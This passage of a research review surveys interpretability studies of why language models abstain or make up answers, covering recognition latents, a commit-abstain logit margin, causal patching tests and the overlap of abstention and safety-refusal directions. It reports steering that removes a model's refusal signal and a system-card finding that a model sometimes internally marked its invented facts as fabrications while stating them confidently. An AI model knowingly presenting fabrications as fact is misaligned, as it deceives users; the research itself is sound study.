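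The post also isolated 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of their invented counterparts. Removing them caused a smaller drop (1.8%) than removing 535 random features (7.0%), so the author concluded that they were not the circuit. This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the random set was five times as large and the shared features had a slightly larger effect per feature.

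Kazei (2026) challenges this account more directly in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba, 784 factual questions. Some were about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that were probably in its training data, and the rest about events after its training data ended. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. All of its 147 refusals were on questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. Recent dates, rather than obscure subjects, seem to make this model decline.

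Kazei also searched the latents of a sparse autoencoder. One latent, linked to the standard opening of a refusal, was active on every refusal. Kazei found no comparable latent for the false answers, which shared only latents for topic and phrasing. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default and abstains only when something triggers it, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The missing latent is fairly weak evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal states. The model's behaviour is stronger evidence, because a model that declines unless it recognises something should have declined at least a few of the obscure questions. The Bielik models, which almost never declined to describe invented athletes, don't appear to have an effective default of declining either.

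Even so, the signal for declining has a similar role in Qwen3-1.7B and in Claude. Kazei steered the model against the refusal direction on 30 questions that it had declined, and at the highest strength about 23 of the replies became false answers. Under the same steering, 28 of 30 correct answers stayed correct. As with Batkin's random sport, removing the refusal produced an answer but not the missing fact. Steering towards refusal was less effective. It made nearly all of 30 false answers open with typical refusal words such as "As of", but only 9 ended as refusals. In the others, the model went on to give an answer anyway.

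Kazei groups Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 3B with Claude as models that abstain by default. The evidence for Gemma is mixed. Ferrando and colleagues found that removing the unknown-entity direction reduced abstention far more than steering with the known-entity latent did. If abstention were on until recognition suppressed it, the opposite would probably happen. Gemma may need a positive signal that a name is unfamiliar before it abstains.

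Llama declined 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. This shows a strong tendency to abstain, but a model that answers by default and reacts strongly to recent dates would behave the same way. Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or declines by default. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This could explain why Llama and Qwen differ, but not why Gemma would behave like Llama.

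No published work seems to have traced the default circuit in a later Claude model, but Anthropic does report how often its newer models abstain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics that a model must answer without looking anything up. Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but gave 6% more false answers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

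A weaker default would have this effect. In the toy version, reducing the contribution of the conversation format lets through more answers of both kinds. But a stronger push towards answering or broader recognition of names and topics would have the same visible effect, so these scores are weak evidence about the mechanism.

### A margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, working backwards from the model's output. They studied ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at the moment before the model writes its first token. At that point the model has a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

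Nguyen and colleagues divided the vocabulary into tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and all the others. The commit-abstain margin of a prompt x is then

Δ(x) = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens).

The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, meaning the logit of its best answering token was 3.25 higher than that of its best abstaining token. Because probability grows exponentially with the logit, the answering token was about 26 times as probable (e to the power 3.25), and the model answered.

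Every attention head and feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, so the margin is also the sum of their contributions, plus a constant. A component's contribution is the dot product of its output and the difference between the two tokens' output directions. In an invented breakdown of the +3.25, the early layers might contribute +5.50, the middle layers +2.00 and the late layers −4.25. The late layers push towards abstaining, but they would have to contribute more than 7.50 in that direction to change the outcome.

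The models always wrote their most probable token, so the sign of the margin determined whether the reply opened with an abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign also matched whether the reply as a whole abstained. Kazei's steered replies often opened like a refusal and then answered, so this match can fail when an experimenter forces the opening.

The questions came from three benchmarks. KUQ contains questions with no definitive answer. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, one of which may be missing. In all three, "unanswerable" describes the question or the material supplied with it, not whether the model has encountered a name before. SQuAD 2.0 could in principle pair a passage about Michael Jordan with a question that the passage doesn't answer, and recognising Jordan wouldn't help the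 model notice that the answer is missing.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The models therefore have usable information about whether a question can be answered. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

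The opposite error was at least as common. The models abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered, so a general bias towards answering can't be the whole problem.

### Early commitment and late correction

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward part. A gate set to 1 leaves a component's output unchanged, and one set to 0 removes it. They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Starting from those settings each time, they continued the tuning once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. Most gates followed the pressure. They classed components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as commitment-promoting, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure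 to open as abstention-promoting.

Together these components form what Nguyen and colleagues call the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit is small, containing a median of 5.2% of a model's components (range 2.0% to 11.8%). Components that promote commitment tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. Counting from the first layer, they outnumber abstention-promoting components by more than two to one at 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, but the two totals are nearly equal by the end.

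The contributions follow a similar course. Even on questions where the model ends up correctly abstaining, the margin in favour of answering grows until about 80% of the depth, then drops sharply. On questions where the model wrongly answers, the margin keeps growing until about 90% of the depth, then falls but stays above zero. Nguyen and colleagues describe the false answer as an early commitment that a late correction fails to overturn.

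They tested what the components do by removing and amplifying them. Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, as their label implies. Removing the commitment-promoting components should have made the models abstain more, but it switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 3.4% the other way. This second removal also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 for removing random sets of the same size.

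This odd result probably comes from how the tuning selects components. It keeps a gate open if the component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, regardless of the direction of the component's overall effect, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The commitment-promoting group therefore contains much of what the model uses to distinguish the two kinds of question, and removing it takes away some of the model's basis for abstaining.

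Moderate amplification had effects closer to what the components' labels predict. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three reduced false answers on unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The claim that these components are inherently too weak rests on tests with much larger factors. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by ten nearly eliminated needless abstentions, while many false answers remained even when the abstention-promoting components were multiplied by 1,000. At such strengths, a single component dominates the state that later layers receive, which never happens on ordinary text. The finding about timing is better evidence that the correction is too weak, because it comes from runs without any intervention.

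Summing the contributions of the circuit's components also discards useful information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with about 69% for the sign of the margin, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A model can thus contain information that a question is unanswerable without that information controlling its reply, which matters for recognition signals too.

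### Two accounts of a false answer

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a name can mistakenly let an answer through. This explains why the model declined to name a paper by Batson but credited Karpathy with a paper by other people, although the two questions differed only in the name. It also explains why strengthening the recognition features could produce a false answer about Batson, and why weakening them could prevent the one about Karpathy. The commit-abstain study didn't vary familiarity, so it doesn't explain such differences between names.

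A correction that is too weak explains false answers that don't depend on any name, such as those about a passage with a missing fact. It also explains why false answers are frequent on questions whose margins are lower than usual but still above zero. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics, as well as names, can inhibit "can't answer", so their circuit might cover some of these cases, but they didn't test it on questions about a supplied text.

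The two accounts differ over what happens to the signal for abstaining. In the first, a gate opens by mistake and recognition suppresses the signal, while in the second, the correction is too weak and a stronger signal outweighs it. The Karpathy case fits the first account, since turning down the recognition features made "can't answer" active again. The late fall in the margin on wrongly answered questions fits the second.

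Findings from Claude Opus 5 hint at the second kind. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and found that when the model invented facts, it sometimes represented them internally as fabrications. A review of its training transcripts also found a surprising number of answers that the model stated confidently but was unsure of. The internal findings came largely from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often the model knowingly invents facts.

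Both could also happen in the same reply. Recognition might weaken the signal for abstaining without removing it, leaving it too weak to overcome the push towards an answer. This happens for Karpathy in the toy version, where C is 1 rather than 0.

Claude seems to start from abstention, while the ten open models build up a push towards answering first. This apparent conflict may reflect differences between the models, since Qwen3-1.7B already suggests that defaults vary, or differences in measurement. Nguyen and colleagues count only what a component contributes directly to the final choice of token, so an early "can't answer" signal that worked through later layers would register only when those layers acted, and would look like a late correction. Measuring the margin on questions about Jordan and Batkin, with and without the recognition signal, would help to separate these possibilities,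 but nobody seems to have done this.

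## Whether the model relies on the recognition signal or can merely be pushed by it

Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma abstain by adding a vector with about twice the norm of the residual stream, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong edits to change Claude's replies. Ordinary prompts don't move these signals nearly as far. A model can therefore respond to steering even if the same signal has little influence on its replies to ordinary prompts.

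Tong Che and Yilong Li investigated this possibility in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They separate four claims that researchers might make about a feature. For the unknown-entity latent and knowledge abstention, these are:

- Association: the latent is active mostly on unfamiliar names.
- Control: changing the latent changes how often the model abstains.
- Sufficiency: giving the latent the value it normally has on an unfamiliar name is enough to make the model abstain.
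- Use: the model's own decision to abstain depends on the latent.

Association and control don't imply sufficiency or use. Suppose a model computes familiarity in two places and only one of them affects its reply. A latent in the other place would track familiarity just as well, and a large enough push along its direction might change the reply by disturbing later layers. Because sufficiency and use concern the model's normal operation, Che and Li test them only with values the feature takes on ordinary inputs.

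### Installation, removal and rescue

The tests use pairs of similar questions, one about a name the model knows (k) and one about a name it doesn't (u). Let z(k) and z(u) be the feature's natural values on the two questions. Let Y(u, z) be the share of unknown-name questions on which the model abstains when the feature has value z, and Y(k, z) the same for known names. The natural contrast is the difference in abstention without any edit:

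D = Y(u, z(u)) − Y(k, z(k)).

Installation runs the known-name question with the feature value from the unknown name. Removal does the reverse. Both results are fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(k, z(u)) − Y(k, z(k))] / D

removal = [Y(u, z(u)) − Y(u, z(k))] / D.

Rescue needs two edits. The experimenter first changes an earlier layer so that the model abstains less on unknown names, then puts the feature back to its natural value in a later layer while the first edit stays in place. If N is the natural abstention rate on unknown names, E the rate after the earlier edit, and R the rate after restoring the feature, then

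rescue = (R − E) / (N − E).

A rescue of 1 means that restoring the feature undoes the whole effect of the earlier edit.

Che and Li's results for Gemma 2 2B illustrate the calculation. The feature is a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown names at layer 15, and the results cover 148 pairs.

| Run | Abstentions out of 148 |
|---|---|
| Known names, no edit | 45 |
| Known names, unknown-name value installed | 56 |
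| Unknown names, no edit | 86 |
| Unknown names, natural value removed | 61 |
| Unknown names, earlier layer edited | 64 |
| Unknown names, earlier layer edited, feature restored | 66 |

The natural contrast is 86 − 45 = 41 abstentions. Installing the feature adds 11 abstentions (0.27 of the contrast), and removing it eliminates 25 (0.61). The earlier edit prevents 22 abstentions, and restoring the feature, the rescue test, brings back only 2 of those (0.09). Che and Li measure sufficiency by the installation fraction. They measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, because either test can miss a feature that the model uses.

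### The two published latents at ordinary strength

Che and Li first repeated the original tests on the two latents. On 800 new names, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent at a strength of 400 raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%, compared with near-total abstention in the original study. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Che and Li used a language model as judge, and when they applied the original list of refusal phrases to the same replies, the steered rate was 92%.

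They then asked 400 new questions about unknown names and set the latent to a chosen value at only the last token of the name. Without any edit, the latent's median value on these questions was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its ordinary values, raised abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.2 to +4.2 points. Setting it to 117.8, the value the published steering reaches, raised abstention to 49.0%.

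The paired tests also gave small effects. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value reproduced 12% of the natural difference in abstentions between known and unknown names, and installing the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%. The corresponding figures for removal were 7% and 20%, respectively. In the unknown-entity installation, 13 replies switched to abstaining and 8 switched to answering, a net gain of 5 abstentions compared with the natural difference of 41.

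With only 148 pairs, these estimates are imprecise. All four intervals include zero, but their upper ends range from 0.24 to 0.39. Neither latent seems to carry most of the contrast at that token, though either could carry a quarter or a third of it. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on the latents, so the measured use of the latents could still rise.

The latents also differ only modestly between known and unknown names. On average, the unknown-entity latent was 4.6 units higher on the unknown name of a pair, slightly less than one standard deviation. Setting the latent to a natural value therefore often changes very little.

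Another test measured accuracy rather than abstention. A model is more likely to answer "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" correctly than the same question about "BFP4F", the video game's abbreviated title. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. When Che and Li copied the entire residual stream at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points.

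This counts against the idea that ordinary increases in the latent help the model recall facts, as they would if the latent normally directed attention heads to the name. It is weak evidence about abstention. The full residual stream, unlike a general familiarity signal, can carry information to later layers about which game the question concerns.

### Could the tests detect a real effect?

The low scores for the latents would mean little if installation and removal gave low scores for every feature, so Che and Li also ran both interventions on two other features.

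One was a refusal direction in the same Gemma model. They computed it from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Then, on 100 new prompts, they set the model's position along this direction to its average for prompts with the refusal instruction, at one layer and one token. This raised refusals by 29 points, so an edit within the natural range can change Gemma's behaviour. But that edit was at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the reply, whereas the recognition edits were at the name. It's probably easier to change a reply from the later position.

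The other feature was a set of 147 latents in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Earlier research had linked them to grammatical agreement, such as following "The nurse" with "is" and "The nurses" with "are". Che and Li measured the difference between the two verbs' logits on new nouns. Installation and removal both scored 0.95 and rescue scored 0.88, so the tests can produce high scores. The comparison with the recognition latents is uneven, though, because 147 latents across six layers have more influence than one latent in one layer.

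The grammar test also showed that the scores depend on how the experimenter writes a value into the model. When Che and Li used a second method that matched the requested latent values far more closely, the scores for installation and rescue fell to 0.80 and 0.56. This makes sense because later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's description of it, and two edits with nearly identical latent values can produce different residual streams. The scores for the recognition latents could also change with another method.

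### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

A single latent may be too narrow a slice of recognition. Che and Li therefore also tested difference-in-means directions, which are broader. Gemma's scores are in the worked example above. For Llama 3.1 8B they used 400 pairs, and the results were almost reversed:

| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
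| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Installing the direction's value on known names raised Llama's abstentions from 120 to 280, close to the 299 for unknown names. Removing it from unknown names lowered abstentions only to 287. Gemma depended on the direction much more than Llama did, but installing it had a modest effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how such asymmetries arise. Two signals, A and B, might each be 1 for an unfamiliar name and 0 for a familiar one. If the model abstains when either signal is 1, setting A to 1 on a familiar name makes it abstain, but setting A to 0 on an unfamiliar name has no effect because B is still 1. If the model abstains only when both signals are 1, setting A to 1 on a familiar name has no effect because B is still 0, but setting A to 0 on an unfamiliar name stops the abstention.

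Either signal seems to be enough to make Llama abstain, while Gemma seems to need both. The rescue scores fit this account for Gemma but not for Llama. If an earlier edit switched off both signals in Gemma, restoring only one should not bring the abstentions back, and it hardly did. In Llama, restoring one signal should have been enough, but it recovered only a quarter of the effect. The earlier edit may have disrupted something else that Llama needs to abstain. In any case, experimenters can't tell whether a model depends on a feature just by testing whether installing it makes the model abstain.

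### Perfect detection and poor control

A model's internal activations can also distinguish invented names from real ones without stopping it from making up answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 that do. From layer 5 onwards, a probe on the residual stream separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC of 1). Yet the model made up an answer to roughly 70% of the questions about invented things.

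The perfect score may partly reflect the odd spelling of names like "Norlandia". But one attention head also separated obscure real things from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Galeone and colleagues then compared a direction for detecting invented names with one for refusing. They built both from the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. Each token has a row in this matrix, and adding that row to the residual stream makes the token more likely. The two directions are:

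- detection: the average row of "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", minus the average row of "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1";
- refusal: the average row of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average row of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

The cosine between the two vectors was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. It stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models from three families, and instruction tuning barely changed it. Galeone and colleagues interpret this stability as a sign of two separate computations, one that detects an unknown name and one that acts on it.

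The choice of words alone could produce much the same value. "I" and "The" have the same role in both directions, while "It" has opposite roles. If all the rows had length 1 and were at right angles, the shared words would give a dot product of 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05. The directions' squared lengths would be 0.4 and 0.5, so the cosine would be 0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.11. Real rows aren't at right angles, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that many models would have similar cosines whether or not they act on recognition, and that these two word lists were unlikely to produce a cosine near 1.

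In the steering experiments, a difference-in-means direction between invented and real things also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Galeone and colleagues think this direction captured differences in how the prompts were built. Adding the direction from the word lists reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. So how well a direction detected invented names was a poor predictor of its effect when added.

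The word-list direction had a larger effect when rotated 15 degrees towards refusal. On 30 hard questions with plausible names, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The rotation itself may have contributed little, since in a comparison of angles on 20 other questions, the original direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

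They also gave an example of why recognition may not affect the output. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, Gemma gave the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99% near the end of the network, apparently because it was about to repeat the name. Removing the detection direction from the residual stream barely changed this prediction. In a small test, Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented name, although its two directions were also nearly at right angles. The angle therefore doesn't determine whether a model abstains.

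In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for recognition latents in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better. Removing 200 of the top latents at once had a far larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to zero.

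If these latents only allowed the model to answer, removing them should have made it abstain. They probably also carry information that the model needs for recall. The 8% is hard to interpret because a model should do better on names it knows, and the labels or scoring may differ from those in the Gemma studies. Still, beating a random control isn't enough, because it showed only that the 200 latents mattered. Discovering that their removal had made the model less accurate required checking the answers.

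### Why the original steering worked

These results are compatible with the original finding that the unknown-entity latent can make Gemma abstain. The edits differed in several ways, including size. Adding one unit of the latent's direction raises its reading by about 0.28, so moving a typical name from 4.8 to 15.5 takes about 38 units, whereas the published steering adds 400 or more.

That difference may be enough to explain the weak effect at ordinary strength. The high setting raised abstention by 12 points. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, an edit a tenth as large would raise it by about 1.2 points, which is close to the observed 1.5. So the experiment doesn't show that strong steering works through an abnormal mechanism. The direction may have the same small effect per unit at every strength, and its ordinary values may vary too little to change abstention much.

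An edit may also change the model's behavior through an abnormal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that editing selected directions can activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs don't use. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction they validated had a larger effect than copying the entire state. Editing part of the state shouldn't normally have a larger effect than copying all of it, so that edit may have introduced something that the natural state lacks.

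Staying within the natural range reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states are at most 1 from the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so isn't a natural state, even though each coordinate came from one. The same can happen when experimenters copy a single latent from one prompt to another. Grant and colleagues stress that many such departures are harmless, because later layers may ignore them.

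Which tokens are edited matters at least as much as the size of the edit. Applying the high value only at the last token of the name raised abstention by 12 points. The published steering reached the same value there but also edited every later token through the end of the user's message, and it raised abstention by 46 points. Most of its effect seems to depend on those later tokens, where the added vector might promote refusal directly instead of making the name look unfamiliar.

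The effect of removing a signal also depends on how much of the model an experimenter edits. In Che and Li's refusal control, removing the refusal direction's natural value at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while deleting the direction from every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit was similarly broad, so it could sharply reduce abstention even if removing the latent's value at one token has little effect.

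Redundancy could hide a feature that the model does use. The commit-abstain circuit that Nguyen and colleagues found had 16 to 36 components in the three models where they tested how much its size depended on their method. Changing just one of those components may not be enough to change the model's behavior. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) demonstrates the problem in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, eight of which are known backups for others. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 0.94.

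Later components can also offset an edit, which researchers call self-repair. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backups restored about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that much of this apparent repair comes from components that always oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, which they found in their experiments. If a signal adds 10 to an outcome and an opposing component subtracts 4, the total is 6. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the outcome falls by 6 rather than 10 without any backup switching on.

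Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions in four models that judged statements as true or false, and found that 52 were counterweights. If recognition also has counterweights, installation and removal would both understate what a latent contributes directly. But a proportional counterweight should weaken the two tests about equally, so it can't explain why installation worked so much better than removal in Llama. Redundancy is a better explanation.

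### How the choice of latent affects the result

Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents for how well they separate known from unknown names, but a latent that does this well may not be effective for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A probe works best when it gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each group. If the dimensions vary independently, the best probe weights each one by the difference between the group averages divided by the within-group variance.

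Suppose two groups differ on average by (3, 1), with variances of 9 and 0.25. The best probe then points along (3/9, 1/0.25), or about (0.33, 4). Steering along the probe would therefore mostly change the second dimension, although most of the difference between the groups lies in the first.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, they found that the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The separation was less clear for a direction representing "unknown". Galeone and colleagues' difference-in-means direction increased fabrication, which shows that a difference in means can also steer poorly if the prompts differ in irrelevant ways.

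The choice of latent can matter a great deal. Galeone and colleagues tested a latent in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. The layer-15 latent in the original study can make the same model abstain on most questions about unknown names. The two experiments also edited different tokens, so the choice of latent may not explain the entire difference.

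The effect of steering also depends on how consistent the model's answers are. Sadeghi and Becker sampled several answers to each of 4,000 factual questions and then steered the models towards "unknown". Abstention rose by 18 to 44 points on questions where the wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. An average over all questions can therefore hide a signal that matters mainly when the model's answers vary. The natural-range tests could have missed such an effect, since they report averages over questions that probably include many with consistent answers.

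### Other signals that could lead to abstention

A weak result for the two latents doesn't show that recognition has no role, because recognition could affect the reply through other latents, later tokens or a combination of signals. Confidence is one possible signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in four models, a calibrated confidence estimate and the confidence the models stated in words each predicted abstention, even after accounting for the other. Steering experiments confirmed that changing a model's confidence can change whether it abstains.

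*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 and isolated the part that doesn't overlap with the calibrated estimate. Pushing this part towards low confidence made the model abstain more. An unfamiliar name could well lower confidence, which could then make the model abstain. In that case, the recognition latents would be mostly a by-product, and editing them would change little even though recognition mattered.

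Claude's circuit may also differ. Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of features at high strengths, rather than single latents, so their results are better evidence that recognition can control Claude's behavior than that Claude relies on it at natural values. No published study appears to have run installation, removal and rescue experiments on Claude's "known entity" features.

The next experiment could build on the alias test, which compared one latent with the entire state at the same token. Copying that whole state between known and unknown names, then counting abstentions, would show how much of the difference in abstentions between them passes through the end of the name. If most of it does, other features at that position must carry what the two published latents don't. If little of it does, an experiment on moral judgments about famous people would also have to look at later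 tokens.

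## Whether lack of knowledge and moral objection lead to refusal by the same route

A model might decline to give Wilson Brown's birth date because it doesn't know it, and LeBron James's phone number because it's private. Both replies may well start with "I'm sorry". If they also depend on the same internal process, a signal about how familiar a name is could affect refusals unrelated to missing knowledge, perhaps including refusals to pass moral judgment.

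Several groups compared knowledge abstention with safety refusal in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that the two behaviours have similar directions in the residual stream, while others found directions almost at right angles. Different prompt choices probably explain much of the conflict. Experiments that change one behaviour and check whether the other changes too are more informative, but their results also conflict.

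### Cosines from 0.05 to 0.79

Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and similar wording within each set. In one example, the prompts ask how to find the phone number of:

- Zane Carter, a character from the novel *The Lost City*;
- Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building;
- the Library of Congress;
- the management office of the user's building.

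The model should abstain on the question about Carter, who doesn't exist, and refuse the one about Johnson to protect her privacy. The question about the Library of Congress is the control for Carter, and the one about the management office is the control for Johnson. The model should answer both controls. Son and colleagues kept a set of four prompts only if all six of their models behaved as intended on every prompt. Three were the ordinary chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The other three were copies of these, trained further, first to abstain when they lack knowledge and then to refuse harmful requests.

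They computed one difference-in-means direction for knowledge (requests like Carter's minus their controls) and one for safety (requests like Johnson's minus theirs). The two directions were most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, and stayed fairly similar after that. In two newer models, the cosine similarity was 0.72 and 0.78. For one of them, Qwen3.5 9B, it was 0.76 on a separate collection of 125 sets based on XSTest.

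Son and colleagues also measured how much of each direction lies along the line halfway between the two, and found 0.92 to 0.95. These scores don't show near-total overlap, because the measure always equals √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two directions. Even two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the safety direction and the knowledge direction averaged 0.049 across all layers and never exceeded 0.183. Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.19 in Qwen3-4B. They compared the knowledge direction and the safety direction that changed replies the most, which they took from layers two apart.

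Lim and colleagues got results in between. They built an abstention direction from three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about a passage that lacks the answer, mathematical problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. Its cosine similarity with a safety direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across models.

| Study | Model | Cosine | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | where the directions are most alike |
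| Aaliyan | Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | top layer for the safety direction |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | average of all layers |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 to 0.68 | one layer per model, chosen for steering |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | two nearby layers |

Gemma 2 9B appears twice, with cosines of 0.71 and 0.12. Differences between models therefore can't be the main explanation.

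### Layers, tokens and training

The choice of layer explains part of the gap. Son and colleagues reported the similarity at the layer where it was greatest, which favours a high figure. Aaliyan averaged over all layers, including the earliest ones, where a model has hardly begun to process the request. But Aaliyan's highest cosine at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18, while Lim and colleagues found at least 0.25 in the same model, so something else must also contribute to the gap.

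Token position probably explains little of the variation in cosines, which range from 0.19 to 0.79 even though Son, Itai, Lim and their colleagues all measured at the last token of the prompt. Measuring there does limit what these studies can show about recognition, because Ferrando and colleagues found their latents at the last token of the name. By the end of the prompt, the residual stream combines the familiarity of the name with the topic, the type of request and whatever the model has already computed about its reply.

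Training has a small effect on the cosine. Son and colleagues trained their models further in both abstaining and refusing, which lowered the cosine by 0.01 to 0.05. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) compared six base models with chat models from the same or closely related families. The chat models' cosines were 0.04 higher on average.

Du and Hu studied questions that have no possible answer, such as cot(−540°), which is undefined. Models often answer anyway, in this case with 0. Across eleven models with up to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible from answerable questions in mathematics and programming with an average AUROC of 0.94. Its average cosine similarity with the safety direction was 0.087, so recognising an impossible question appears almost unrelated to refusing a harmful one.

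That figure depends on the method. Before computing the direction for impossible questions, Du and Hu removed the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary the most. Without this step, the average cosine was 0.24, and the highest was 0.78. They attribute about four fifths of the larger figure to features such as topic and format. This seems right, but the same model and prompts can give a cosine near 0.1 or well above it, depending on what the researchers remove first.

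The models in this study also almost never used standard refusal language when asked an impossible question, so the direction mostly marks that the model has registered a problem. Son and colleagues, by contrast, selected prompts that every model declined to answer. Du and Hu derived a second direction from the models' behaviour by contrasting replies that pointed out the problem with replies that ignored it. This direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the first direction but only 0.08 with the safety direction. So even pointing out the problem looks different from a safety refusal, at least in mathematics and code. The study didn't cover unfamiliar names.

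### Prompts that differ in more than one way

The high cosines that Son and colleagues found are most likely due to the prompts. Zane Carter and Sarah Johnson are people, while the Library of Congress and the management office are institutions. Subtracting the controls therefore leaves some of the difference between people and institutions in both directions. This shared difference raises the cosine, although it has nothing to do with declining.

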